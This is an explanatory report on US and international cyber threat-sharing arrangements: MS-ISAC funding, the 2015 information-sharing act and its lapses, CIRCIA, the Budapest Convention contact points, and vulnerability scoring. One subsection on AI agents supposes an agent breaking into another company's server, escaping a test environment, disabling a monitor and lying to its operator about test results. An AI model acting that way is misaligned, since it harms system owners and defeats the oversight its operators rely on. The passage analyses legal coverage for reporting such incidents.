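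Faster warnings help only if someone at the utility can act on them. A large bank employs analysts who can spot an attack, write it up and feed other banks' indicators into its defenses. A small water utility may have nobody to do this, so it contributes little and benefits less from what it receives. Banks also face criminals who try the same fraud on one bank after another, so a competitor's warning is useful within hours. These differences in money, staff and shared attackers probably explain more of the gap between the two centers than how the centers are organized.

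Even FS-ISAC has members that mostly receive information, such as the small banks that take only critical warnings. It can support them because large banks pay more and know more. Centers for poorer sectors have fewer members like these large banks and may need an outside funder.

### MS-ISAC loses its federal money

MS-ISAC, run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, had federal funding for two decades, which let it offer state and local governments free alerts, help with incidents and network monitoring. In March 2025 CISA cut $10 million, about half of MS-ISAC's budget, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). The nonprofit covered the shortfall, spending more than $1 million a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cuts Federal Funding for MS-ISAC Cybersecurity Program*.

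The remaining federal support ended on 30 September 2025, when the nonprofit's cooperative agreement with CISA expired. The government considered the center redundant with other federal programs and said its priorities had changed, according to GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*. MS-ISAC then began charging for membership.

On the day the funding ended, MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories. By June 2026 it had 5,618, a fall of about 70%, including only 21 states and two territories, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost what a state official called "a shared operating picture". Kentucky decided that membership wasn't worth the price. John Gilligan, who heads the nonprofit, called keeping almost half the states at such short notice a "huge success".

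Just over half of the remaining members joined through statewide deals, in which a state pays for all its local governments. Eleven states had committed to such deals by February 2026, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026), and the National Association of Counties counted 16 in November. These deals cover small towns, as the federal grant once did, but only in states that choose to pay.

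They also make coverage hard to measure. The Texas deal opened the services to more than 6,000 public bodies, more than MS-ISAC's entire membership in June. Both figures can be right only if many of those bodies are entitled to the services but have not enrolled.

The center's data supply fell much less than its membership. The number of devices and sensors had declined only slightly by June, and Gilligan said the threat information was as good as before. He has an interest in saying so, but the pattern is plausible if most of the departing members had supplied little data. In that case, the departures mainly hurt the places that relied on warnings from others. Those places may also find cyber insurance harder to afford, because insurers consider ISAC membership.

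Federal grants could help governments pay, but the rules have been confusing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which runs the grants, first barred governments from spending them on MS-ISAC services. It later allowed them to buy individual services but not memberships that bundle services, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). The nonprofit Center for Internet Security now tells governments in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that the money can pay for both, so the agency may have relaxed its rule again. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a bill to restore MS-ISAC's federal funding.

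MS-ISAC has cut staff and automated more of its work, including onboarding new members. In June 2026 it had 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million, and 254 of them received free or discounted membership. Gilligan would not say how long the nonprofit would keep subsidizing the center.

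## Laws that protect companies when they share threat information

A company's lawyers may object to sharing details of an attack because of the legal risks. The company's logs might contain customers' messages, so customers could sue for breach of privacy. Competitors that exchange information could face an antitrust claim. If a company gives the government its lawyers' analysis of a break-in, it might lose the right to keep that analysis out of court. If it describes its factory controls, it might lose trade secrets. Journalists or rivals could request the documents under public-records laws, and a regulator might treat the company's warning as evidence of poor security.

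Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reduce these risks. Lawyers call it "CISA 2015", which is easily confused with CISA, the agency created three years later. Sharing under the Act is voluntary, and its protections have lapsed twice.

### What companies may share, and with whom

The Act covers two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is information necessary to describe or identify a threat or a vulnerability. This definition is broader than the one responders usually use, because it includes the method an intruder used, the flaw itself and the harm done. A "defensive measure", such as a firewall rule, detects, prevents or limits a threat. The definition of a defensive measure excludes anything that damages or breaks into someone else's computers, so the Act doesn't authorize victims to hack back.

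Companies can share this information with one another, with ISACs, and with federal, state and local governments, but only to protect computer systems or the data on them. According to DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), a researcher who warns a hacked supplier's customers meets this requirement, but a competitor who spreads the supplier's name to sell its own product does not.

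When a company shares threat information with a federal agency, its immunity from lawsuits over the sharing depends on the route it uses. It is immune if it uses DHS's official channels, which include Automated Indicator Sharing, a web form and e-mail to CISA. It is also immune if it tells its own federal regulator about a threat, or discusses with any agency an indicator it has already shared through a protected route. A company that goes to the FBI first gets the Act's other protections but not this immunity, even if the FBI immediately forwards the information to DHS. However, DHS and DOJ say that reporting a crime to the police rarely raises liability problems.

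The Act does not cover sharing with foreign governments. A US company that writes directly to a national CERT inside a foreign ministry may be acting lawfully, but it has none of the Act's protections, which is a serious gap for cross-border response. The company can instead report to CISA and let the agency contact its foreign counterpart, though this takes longer. Sharing with foreign companies is covered, unless a foreign government controls them closely enough for them to count as a "foreign power".

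Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that isn't directly related to the threat and that it knows is about a specific person. It can do this by hand or with software. In a report on a fraudulent e-mail, the company can usually include the sender's address but usually has to remove the recipients' names. "Senior management" is normally enough to describe the targets. A company that knowingly leaves in irrelevant personal information loses all of the Act's protections for that report.

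The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* requires recipients of threat information to secure it and obey any lawful restrictions the sender imposes. This may give TLP labels some indirect legal force in the United States, because a company that ignores one might be sharing information in a way the Act does not authorize.

### What the Act protects against

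| The lawyer's fear | Protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and other lawsuits | The Act overrides conflicting laws, and courts must promptly dismiss suits over the sharing | State and local governments don't get the immunity unless they provide utility services |
| Antitrust claims | Companies may exchange indicators, defensive measures and help with a threat | Price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and exchanging customer lists remain illegal |
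| Loss of privilege or trade secrets | Giving information to the federal government doesn't waive either | Doesn't apply when companies share with one another |
| Public-records requests | Information shared with federal, state or local government is exempt | Covers only indicators and defensive measures |
| Use by regulators | Governments can't use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement | It can inform new cybersecurity rules |

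The antitrust exemption probably matters least, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already said in 2014 that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The immunity from lawsuits matters more, but under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), it applies only to monitoring one's network and to sharing or receiving information, so customers can still sue over the break-in itself.

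Under the same provision, the Act creates no duty to share, to warn others or to act on a warning. This helps small organizations that receive more alerts than they can read. But most towns in MS-ISAC can't use the immunity. A town that runs its own water supply can claim it for that work.

Suppose intruders break into a hospital. The hospital uses CISA's web form to report the address of the intruders' server, the fingerprints of their files, the flaw they used and the general types of records they took, after removing the names of patients and employees. The law covers this report, so if a patient sued the hospital for sending it, the court would have to dismiss the case.

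The hospital then copies an infected computer's entire hard drive and sends it to another hospital for comparison. The drive holds patient records and years of correspondence, most of it unnecessary for describing the attack. DHS and DOJ warn that sharing a whole drive may fall outside the Act, and that the same limits apply to network logs shared in bulk. Without the Act's protection, the hospital would have to defend itself under ordinary privacy law. It could have kept that protection by extracting the indicators and sharing only those, but this takes skilled staff, whom smaller organizations often lack.

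### Would a report about an AI agent qualify?

The Act doesn't mention AI, so a report that an AI agent exceeded its operator's limits qualifies for protection only if it fits the general terms in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024). A "cybersecurity threat" is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. This definition doesn't require a human attacker, an outsider or a malicious motive.

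The easiest case is an AI agent that breaks into another company's server without being told to. The server's owner gave no permission, so the flaw the agent used, the addresses it connected from and the data it took should all count as threat indicators.

An agent that escapes from a test environment inside its developer's network is a harder case, because the developer gave the agent some access. But the definition of an indicator includes security vulnerabilities, meaning any attribute of hardware, software or procedure that could help defeat a security control. A hole in the test environment meets that definition even if no one has attacked it. The developer could also argue that the agent's tendency to look for such holes is an attribute of software.

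If the agent disables a monitor, whether the Act applies depends on whether the monitor was a "security control", meaning something that guards against unauthorized efforts to harm systems or data. A program that watches for stolen passwords is one, but a program that checks whether the agent's answers are honest probably isn't. The Act also probably doesn't cover an agent that lies to its operator about test results, or makes a bad payment using access it legitimately has, unless the incident also exposes a security flaw.

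A rule that detects the agent's typical commands would count as a defensive measure if it protected a computer system. Retraining the model to stop attacking its test environment might also count, but retraining it to stop flattering users would not.

Much of the evidence about an incident may not qualify, even when the incident itself does. Other developers would want long transcripts of what the agent did and why, but these resemble the hospital's hard drive because they may contain users' conversations and much else that isn't needed to describe a threat. DHS and DOJ allow context where it is necessary, such as examples of normal behavior next to abnormal behavior, so selected passages are safer to share than complete logs.

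The developer also gets less protection than it may want. The Act would shield it from suits over the warning, but not from a suit by the company whose server its agent entered. The Act's bar on regulators covers only lawful activity, and the agent's break-in may not be lawful.

Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call, in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he wants Congress to add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, which copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), GAO reported in November 2026 that experts considered uncertainty about liability a key reason for reluctance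 to share information about AI tools. An amendment naming AI agents would remove much of the doubt about escapes and disabled monitors. To cover incidents that don't threaten computer security, Congress would need to extend the Act's purpose as well as its definitions.

### Two lapses and three extensions

The Act's original text, in the U.S. Code's *Effective period* (2019), set it to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025, but kept protections for anything companies had done before then. Congress missed the deadline to renew it during a government shutdown and has since relied on short extensions.

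| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force under the original Act |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a spending law for the fiscal year |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under another stopgap |

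Lawyers disagree about whether companies had protection during the gaps. CISA's guidance treats both gaps as lapses, but *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the February 2026 renewal as retroactive to the original expiry. The renewal's wording gives that reading some support. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, Congress simply replaced the end date, so the text now describes one unbroken period that began in 2015. But Senator Gary Peters had proposed a bill that expressly made the liability protection retroactive, which suggests he doubted that a new date would be enough. A company sued over something it shared in October 2025 could argue that it was protected, but a court might disagree.

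Members of both parties support a long-term renewal. The House passed a defense bill in July 2026 that would extend the Act through 2035, and in November 35 industry groups urged negotiators to keep that provision. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long extension. He wants it to ban federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, a demand that reflects his anger at CISA's past work on online misinformation. Peters accuses him of confusing the law with the agency.

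### What companies did during the lapse

There is little evidence that sharing collapsed. Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, though he thought the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share or existing ones from sharing more. His members are mostly companies with a professional interest in threat intelligence, so they may be among the last to stop, and a hospital or a manufacturer could have reacted differently.

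Law firms urged caution. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) told companies to review their sharing relationships immediately and determine whether they could continue. Goodwin (2025) suggested reconsidering how much risk to take in sharing sensitive indicators, especially early or uncertain ones. If companies followed this advice, the lapse would have delayed the warnings that are most useful before an attack spreads, but the advice alone doesn't show whether they did.

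Wiley Rein credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against US telecommunications networks. As evidence, it quotes an FBI official who praised the companies for inviting in the bureau's technical teams. The official doesn't mention the Act in the quoted remarks, which date from 16 October 2025, during the Act's first lapse.

Participation in Automated Indicator Sharing had already fallen sharply before the lapses, so legal protection was not enough to keep participants. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warns that sharing, and even the market for security services, might collapse if the Act's explicit authorizations disappeared. The first lapse provides little evidence for this warning, but companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the law, so a permanent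 expiry could have larger effects.

### The loss of CIPAC

In March 2025 DHS also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), under which officials and infrastructure companies had met for broader discussions since 2006. CIPAC exempted these meetings from a law that generally requires federal advisory committees to open their meetings and records to the public. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, lacks liability protection, which has caused a dispute.

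The 2015 Act fills only part of that gap. A power company that emails an attacker's network addresses to CISA has the Act's protection with or without a council. But if rival power companies met officials to plan how they would share spare transformers after an attack, the immunity for sharing indicators probably wouldn't apply, because the plan would describe no threat or flaw. The antitrust exemption might apply, because it also covers assistance in limiting a cybersecurity threat.

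### Compulsory reporting under CIRCIA

Once its rule is in force, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered organizations in critical sectors to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The European Union already imposes similar deadlines, and separate laws govern reports of AI incidents.

CISA missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for the final CIRCIA rule. It announced another round of public meetings, beginning in March 2026, according to NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*. The rule has been under White House review since 1 October, and companies don't have to report under CIRCIA until it takes effect.

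Compulsory reporting addresses the free-rider problem, because a company can't leave the work to its competitors. It also gives the government a more complete count of attacks than voluntary reporting would. But the reports go only from companies to CISA, and only after an incident has occurred. CIRCIA's definition in the U.S. Code excludes incidents that are imminent but haven't actually jeopardized a system. A bank that blocks a new fraud before any employee falls for it therefore has nothing to report, though other banks would benefit from a warning.

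CIRCIA has protections similar to those of the 2015 Act. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes laws, reports are exempt from public-records requests and can't by themselves be the basis for a lawsuit, and regulators generally can't use them as a basis for enforcement. CISA must remove the reporter's identity before it passes information to other companies. Voluntary sharing can't replace these reports because Automated Indicator Sharing doesn't collect the detail that regulators usually require.

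### The privacy objection

Privacy was a primary concern when Congress debated the 2015 Act, and critics have good reason to worry about its text. The Act overrides other privacy laws, and people can't sue a company for sharing their data in accordance with it. A company must remove only information it knows to be personal and irrelevant, so it may comply even if it doesn't look closely at what its software sends. DHS automatically passes the indicators it receives to other agencies, including the Justice and Defense Departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Act could therefore give intelligence agencies and the police information that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain.

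Defenders of the Act reply that most indicators are technical data, and that the standard fields in Automated Indicator Sharing leave little room for anything else. Federal agencies must notify Americans whose personal information they have shared in violation of the Act. The Congressional Research Service notes that recent inspector general reviews found no such violations, and GAO found that agencies had met the Act's requirements for removing personal information.

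These reviews are reassuring about the federal program, but they tested whether agencies followed the rules, and critics complain that the rules are too permissive. The reviews also provide little evidence about what companies send one another, which the Act protects without requiring any report to the government. Congress could partly address the critics' complaint by requiring companies to make a reasonable search for personal information, but this would slow warnings and add work for the organizations that already find sharing hardest.

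## The Budapest Convention's round-the-clock contact points

When a national CERT asks a foreign team to have a criminal's server disconnected and its records kept, the foreign team can decline. Police can make a similar request under a treaty, the Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention. It was drawn up by the Council of Europe, a 46-nation organization separate from the European Union. The convention took effect in 2004 and is open to countries outside Europe. Papua New Guinea became the 82nd party in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). Article 35 requires each party to keep a contact point, a named office that foreign investigators can reach at any hour.

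### What each country must provide

A contact point must give immediate help with investigations of computer crimes and any other crime that left electronic evidence. This can include murder, according to *24/7 Points of Contact Under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2022), a guide from SIRIUS, an EU project that helps investigators obtain evidence from abroad.

Under Article 35, the contact point gives technical advice, such as how to trace or stop an attack, and has data preserved before anyone can delete it. It collects evidence, explains what local law requires and locates suspects. If national law doesn't let it do one of these things itself, it must quickly find an authority that can. Its staff must have suitable training and equipment.

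Each country decides where to put its contact point, and most choose the police. The Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025) counts 68 contact points in police forces, 19 in prosecution services, and three each in security services, justice ministries and cybersecurity bodies. Thirteen countries have more than one.

### From preservation to evidence

Suppose the hospital in the earlier ransomware example goes to the police, who learn that the intruders rented a server abroad. The server's logs might show who paid for it and where they connected from. But the intruders can erase the logs in seconds, and hosting companies routinely delete old records. So the police first ask for preservation, which means the company keeps a copy of the data but doesn't hand it over.

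The investigators' contact point sends the request to preserve data to the contact point in the server's country. Under Article 29 of the convention, the request must name the offense under investigation, summarize the facts, identify the data and explain why the company needs to preserve it. It must also state that a formal request for the data will follow. The foreign country can refuse on limited grounds, for example if it considers the offense political or thinks that helping would harm its security.

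In tests, more than half of contact points answered an e-mail within an hour. Local law then determines how soon the hosting company must act. Many countries let their authorities order data preservation without going to court, according to the Council of Europe's *Assessment report on Mutual Legal Assistance* (2017). Article 29 requires preservation to last at least 60 days.

If the foreign authorities discover that the intruders reached the server through an Internet provider in a third country, Article 30 requires those authorities to disclose enough traffic data to identify the provider and the route. Traffic data shows where a communication came from, where it went and when, but not what it contained. The police can then send a preservation request to the third country before the provider's records disappear too.

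To see the preserved data, the police normally need mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one country's authorities gather evidence for another's. The request typically goes from a prosecutor to a central office, often in the justice ministry, then to the equivalent office abroad, and then to a local prosecutor or court that can compel the company to hand over the data. Article 31 calls for a fast response when the data is especially likely to disappear. In practice, responses took 6 to 24 months, according to *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis' summary of an assessment that the convention's committee of member states adopted in 2014.

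Once the formal request arrives, Article 29 requires the foreign country to preserve the data until it decides on the request. National laws may make this difficult. In Chile, a preservation order lasts 90 days and authorities can extend it by at most a month, the country's representative said at the contact points' annual meeting (Council of Europe, *2024 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points*, 2024). Even the fastest response in the 2014 assessment took two months longer than that. Unless Chilean law provides another way to hold it, the data could be lost while the request is pending.

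### How much investigators use it

Members use the network mainly for urgent cooperation, "in particular for preservation requests", according to the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2024). Preservation suits a quick channel because it commits neither side to much. The country receiving the request reveals nothing about its residents, and it can still refuse to hand over the data later.

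The committee's recent progress reports give figures for members, meetings and response times but not for requests, so they do not show how many requests were made or exactly what share were for preserving data. In 2014 the committee recommended that countries consider keeping statistics on legal assistance. By the 2017 review, 22 of the 41 parties that replied had such figures or systems that could produce them, and eight said figures were unavailable or impossible to compile. Portugal and Germany pointed out that judicial authorities in different countries often deal with each other directly, so no central office sees all the requests.

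The SIRIUS project reports that in a survey of EU police, 31% of respondents said their department had successfully used the network in the previous year to request the disclosure of data held abroad, while 40% reported a general lack of awareness of it. The question was about disclosure, so departments that had only asked for preservation may have answered no. Even so, the network is probably underused given the lack of awareness.

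Individual cases show that the network can work. In May 2024, Spanish investigators looking into online child sexual exploitation asked the Philippines for basic subscriber information, such as the name on an account. The Philippine authorities supplied it in time, according to their representative at the 2024 meeting.

### Slow answers and unclear powers

The Council of Europe runs the network's secretariat, which checks twice a year that the contact points are reachable. The table shows how many countries had replied by each time listed in two of these tests. The results of the earlier test come from the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2023).

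| Time since the message | June 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | 24 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 38 |
| 12 hours | 59 | 60 |
| 24 hours | 61 | 62 |
| Last reply | 68, within 6 days | 68, within 30 hours |

The slowest countries improved a great deal between the tests, while the number that replied within an hour fell slightly. In both tests, at least six countries took more than a day, during which a suspect could delete files. The tests measure only whether someone answers a message, which is much easier than getting a company to preserve data overnight. Ten countries' contact details changed around the time of the February test, so parts of the directory were probably out of date.

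Staffing is a recurring problem. In 2014 the committee asked countries to provide trained staff and to confirm systematically that they had received requests. Ten years later, the moderator of the annual meeting was still urging contact points to acknowledge requests promptly. He also reminded them to assign dedicated staff who are available at all hours and have backup. Belgium's representative stressed that staff need to know the subject. Small countries probably find staffing hardest, since round-the-clock coverage takes several people even if requests are rare.

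Some contact points have lacked clear powers. In the 2017 review, 20 countries said their law specifically provided for preservation, while Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia and France relied on powers implied by other laws. The review named Hungary, Mauritius and Turkey as either demanding full legal assistance before preserving data or failing to comply in some other way. Demanding legal assistance first defeats the purpose, because the data may be gone months before the paperwork is complete. These findings are nine years old, and some countries may have changed their laws since.

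New members often have to decide which agency does what. By the 2024 meeting, Tunisia's interior and justice ministries had not yet coordinated their procedures for handling requests, and at the meeting Grenada's representative asked other countries what role its CERT should play in criminal investigations. Experienced members help with such questions. For example, Serbia's contact point supported an exercise for five Pacific countries in Fiji in August 2025.

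The slower stage has gaps too. The Council of Europe has been compiling a second directory, of the authorities that handle legal assistance and extradition. By June 2025, eight of the 78 parties had not supplied their details, according to its update for that month's committee meeting. An investigator could therefore get data preserved within a day and then struggle to find out where to send the formal request.

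Money may soon become a more serious problem. The Octopus Project, which pays for much of the committee's work, depends on voluntary contributions. Its funding will run out by January 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026). Countries would still have to maintain their contact points under Article 35, but they might lose some of the meetings and training that keep the network working.

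### Emergency requests are not yet in force

The convention's Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022, would let contact points do more than preserve data. It defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. A ransomware attack that shut down an intensive care unit would probably qualify, but the theft of a company's customer records would not.

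In an emergency, Article 9 would let a contact point ask its foreign counterpart for immediate help in getting specific data from a service provider, without first making a legal assistance request. The data could include the content of messages. For other kinds of emergency help, Article 10 would let investigators send a legal assistance request that the foreign country must expedite. They could send it through the contact points.

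The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists 52 signatories but only four ratifications, from Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica. After a fifth, the protocol would apply only among the countries that had ratified it, so at first an emergency request could reach very few of the convention's 82 parties. The United States, home to many of the largest online services, has signed the protocol but not ratified it.

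In June 2026 the committee endorsed a template for Article 9 requests and encouraged contact points to consider whether they would need more capacity. Until the protocol takes effect, police can ask some companies directly. Google has a form for emergency disclosure, and TikTok told the 2024 meeting that its emergency team works around the clock. Direct requests reduce the harm from the delay, but the company decides whether to comply.

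### Overlapping networks

The Budapest network copied one that the G8, a group of large industrial democracies and Russia, set up in 1998. The G8 network's English-speaking contact points could get data preserved while formal requests were on their way. The G8 is now the G7, and the US Department of Justice manages its network. The G7 network had 101 members by October 2024, while 76 countries had Budapest contact points that December. Its members don't have to join a treaty, which may explain why it is larger, but membership gives them no legal duty to answer requests.

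Interpol, the international police organization, has its own round-the-clock network. Slovakia and Côte d'Ivoire put their Budapest contact points in their national Interpol bureaus, so the same people may answer for both networks there. At the 2024 meeting, participants recommended that countries in several networks consider using the same staff for all of them. This seems sensible, because an investigator with an urgent request gains little from having several numbers to call if nobody is sure who will act.

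The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, would add another network. Its Article 41 closely follows Article 35 of the Budapest Convention, but it covers electronic evidence only of serious crimes and of offenses the UN convention defines, rather than of any crime. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reported in early December that the convention had three of the 40 ratifications it needs. Ninety-six countries have signed it, but the United States has not.

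Article 41 would mostly duplicate what countries in the Budapest Convention already have. It would matter more for cooperation with countries outside the convention, which include China, Russia and India. But a request is useful only if the recipient is willing to act on it, and governments disagree about what should count as a crime. Russia has proposed a supplementary protocol that would cover extremism and offenses involving historical content, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). The EU and its members want any additional offenses to be narrow and specific to computers. If Russia's version prevailed, contact points in democracies might receive many requests they felt they had to refuse.

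A separate UN list, the Global Points of Contact Directory, is for diplomacy rather than policing. It lets governments reach each other during a serious incident, especially when one suspects another of causing it. The directory opened in May 2024, after a UN working group on information security agreed on its design. A government that chooses to join can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one, which may be its national CERT. The contacts have no treaty duty to preserve data or provide help.

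| Network | Basis | Participation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 35 | Treaty in force | 82 parties | Criminal investigations |
| G7 | Political agreement | 101 members (October 2024) | Criminal investigations, mainly preservation |
| Interpol | Interpol membership | Interpol's member countries | Police cooperation |
| UN convention, Article 41 | Treaty not yet in force | 3 of the 40 ratifications needed | Criminal investigations |
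| UN directory | Voluntary | UN members that join | Communication between governments during serious incidents |

### No crime, no remit

The Council of Europe describes the Budapest network as a tool for investigating crimes and collecting evidence of them. It has no remit to warn of or contain an accident when nobody suspects a crime. In July 2024, for example, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed computers at hospitals, airports and banks around the world. Victims needed repair instructions, which the company and national CERTs could supply. A police contact point had no offense to name in a preservation request, and Article 35 did not require it to warn anyone.

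The boundary is less clear in the first hours, when people may not know whether they are facing an attack. Police who suspect an attack can open an investigation and have data preserved, and that data may later show that the event was an accident. But preserving data does not protect the next victim. The few contact points in cybersecurity bodies may also be able to issue warnings, but they would do so under their national mandates and through incident response teams' own channels.

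The convention's main computer offenses, such as illegal access, also require intent. If an AI agent broke into a foreign server without instruction, police could use the network while they investigated whether a person had directed it. If they concluded that nobody had, they would have no basis for further requests unless national law made the operator's negligence a crime.

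## How incidents and vulnerabilities are scored for severity

Response teams receive more reports than they can handle at once, so they use severity scores to decide what to deal with first. Vulnerability scores estimate how much damage a flaw could do, or how likely attackers are to use it. Incident scores rate an event that is already under way. The two can differ widely because a serious flaw may never lead to an incident, and one stolen password can cause a severe incident even on a fully patched network.

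### Three ways to rank a flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains, rates flaws from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or above are Critical. Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in Log4j, scored 10. Version 3 of CVSS remained the most widely used, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). In that version, an assessor makes eight choices. Four concern how easily an attacker could use the flaw: whether the attack works over a network, how complex it is, what access rights it requires, and whether a user has to do something, such as click a link. Three concern harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data or systems. The last is whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.

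Each choice has a numerical value. High harm to confidentiality, for instance, counts as 0.56, low harm as 0.22 and no harm as 0, as *From Description to Score* (2025) explains. If the damage stays within the component, the calculation is:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction
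- Score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

A flaw scores 9.8 if anyone on the Internet can easily use it, without a password or a user's help, to take over a program completely. Its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87, and its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The score is the sum of the two, 9.76, rounded up to one decimal place.

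The constants reproduce the judgment of the experts who maintain the system quite well, although they look arbitrary. NIST compared the equation's scores with the nearest set of scores that fully matched the experts' recorded opinions, and found an average gap of 0.13 points and a maximum of 0.40. This is good evidence that the equation captures what experts think about severity, but not that attackers choose their targets the same way.

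FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker*. CISA keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have already used. Federal agencies have to fix each listed flaw by a due date.

The table shows how a hospital with two unpatched flaws might see them. The figures are invented.

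| | Flaw in an imaging program | Flaw in a remote-access gateway |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 9.8 (Critical) | 6.1 (Medium) |
| EPSS probability | 0.3% | 60% |
| On CISA's list | No | Yes |

The hospital would fix the imaging program first if it went by CVSS, and the gateway first if it went by EPSS or CISA's list. Starting with the gateway is usually better, because attackers are already using the gateway's flaw. But EPSS doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do, so the hospital shouldn't leave the imaging program unfixed for long.

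Attackers also target flaws with middling severity scores. In the first week of September 2026, decoy computers run by the nonprofit Shadowserver recorded attempts to exploit a Citrix flaw scored 6.1, along with several flaws scored 9.8, according to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation.

### Why severity failed as a filter in 2026

The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE records for 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) reports that by the middle of the year, new records were running more than 46% above the original forecast by FIRST's team, which then expected about 66,000 for the whole year.

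VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks AI-assisted searches account for most of the new records. Another cause, according to Zero Day Clock, is that the CVE program has allowed more organizations to issue identifiers. Some of the growth therefore reflects better record-keeping rather than more discoveries.

About 1.4% of the flaws are known to have been exploited, a share that VulnCheck calls stable. That would be about 1,400 of the 2026 total. An analysis cited by Trend Micro found that about 7% of flaws in 2025 were critical. At the same rate, there would have been about 7,000 critical flaws in 2026 by mid-November. A company that fixed all of these first would spend at least four-fifths of its effort on flaws not known to have been exploited, and would still miss exploited flaws with lower scores.

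The 1.4% figure is rough because people count exploitation differently. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's researchers found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August. Zero Day Clock counted 674 new entries in catalogs of exploited flaws over eight months. Part of the difference is probably that catalogs can add old flaws, and Zero Day Clock warns against dividing its entries by the number of new records. Attackers have also had less time to exploit recently discovered flaws. Even so, all of these counts are far below the number of critical scores.

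Flaws found with AI don't seem safer to ignore than other flaws. Of 1,061 that VulnCheck (2026) attributed to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, by the end of June. Even if the percentage stays steady, doubling the total number of flaws doubles the number that defenders urgently need to fix.

CISA's list is a better filter than a CVSS score, but it can lag behind attacks. OpenEMR is free medical records software used by an estimated 100,000 providers. In *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, Baines (2026) reports that five newly published OpenEMR flaws received CVE identifiers on 8 November, and attackers began trying them on VulnCheck's decoys within 24 hours. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, none of which was on CISA's list by 4 December. Baines works for VulnCheck, which offers a rival list, and an attack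 on a decoy doesn't prove that anyone broke into a clinic. But a clinic that relied on CISA's list would have had no warning from it while attackers were already looking for targets.

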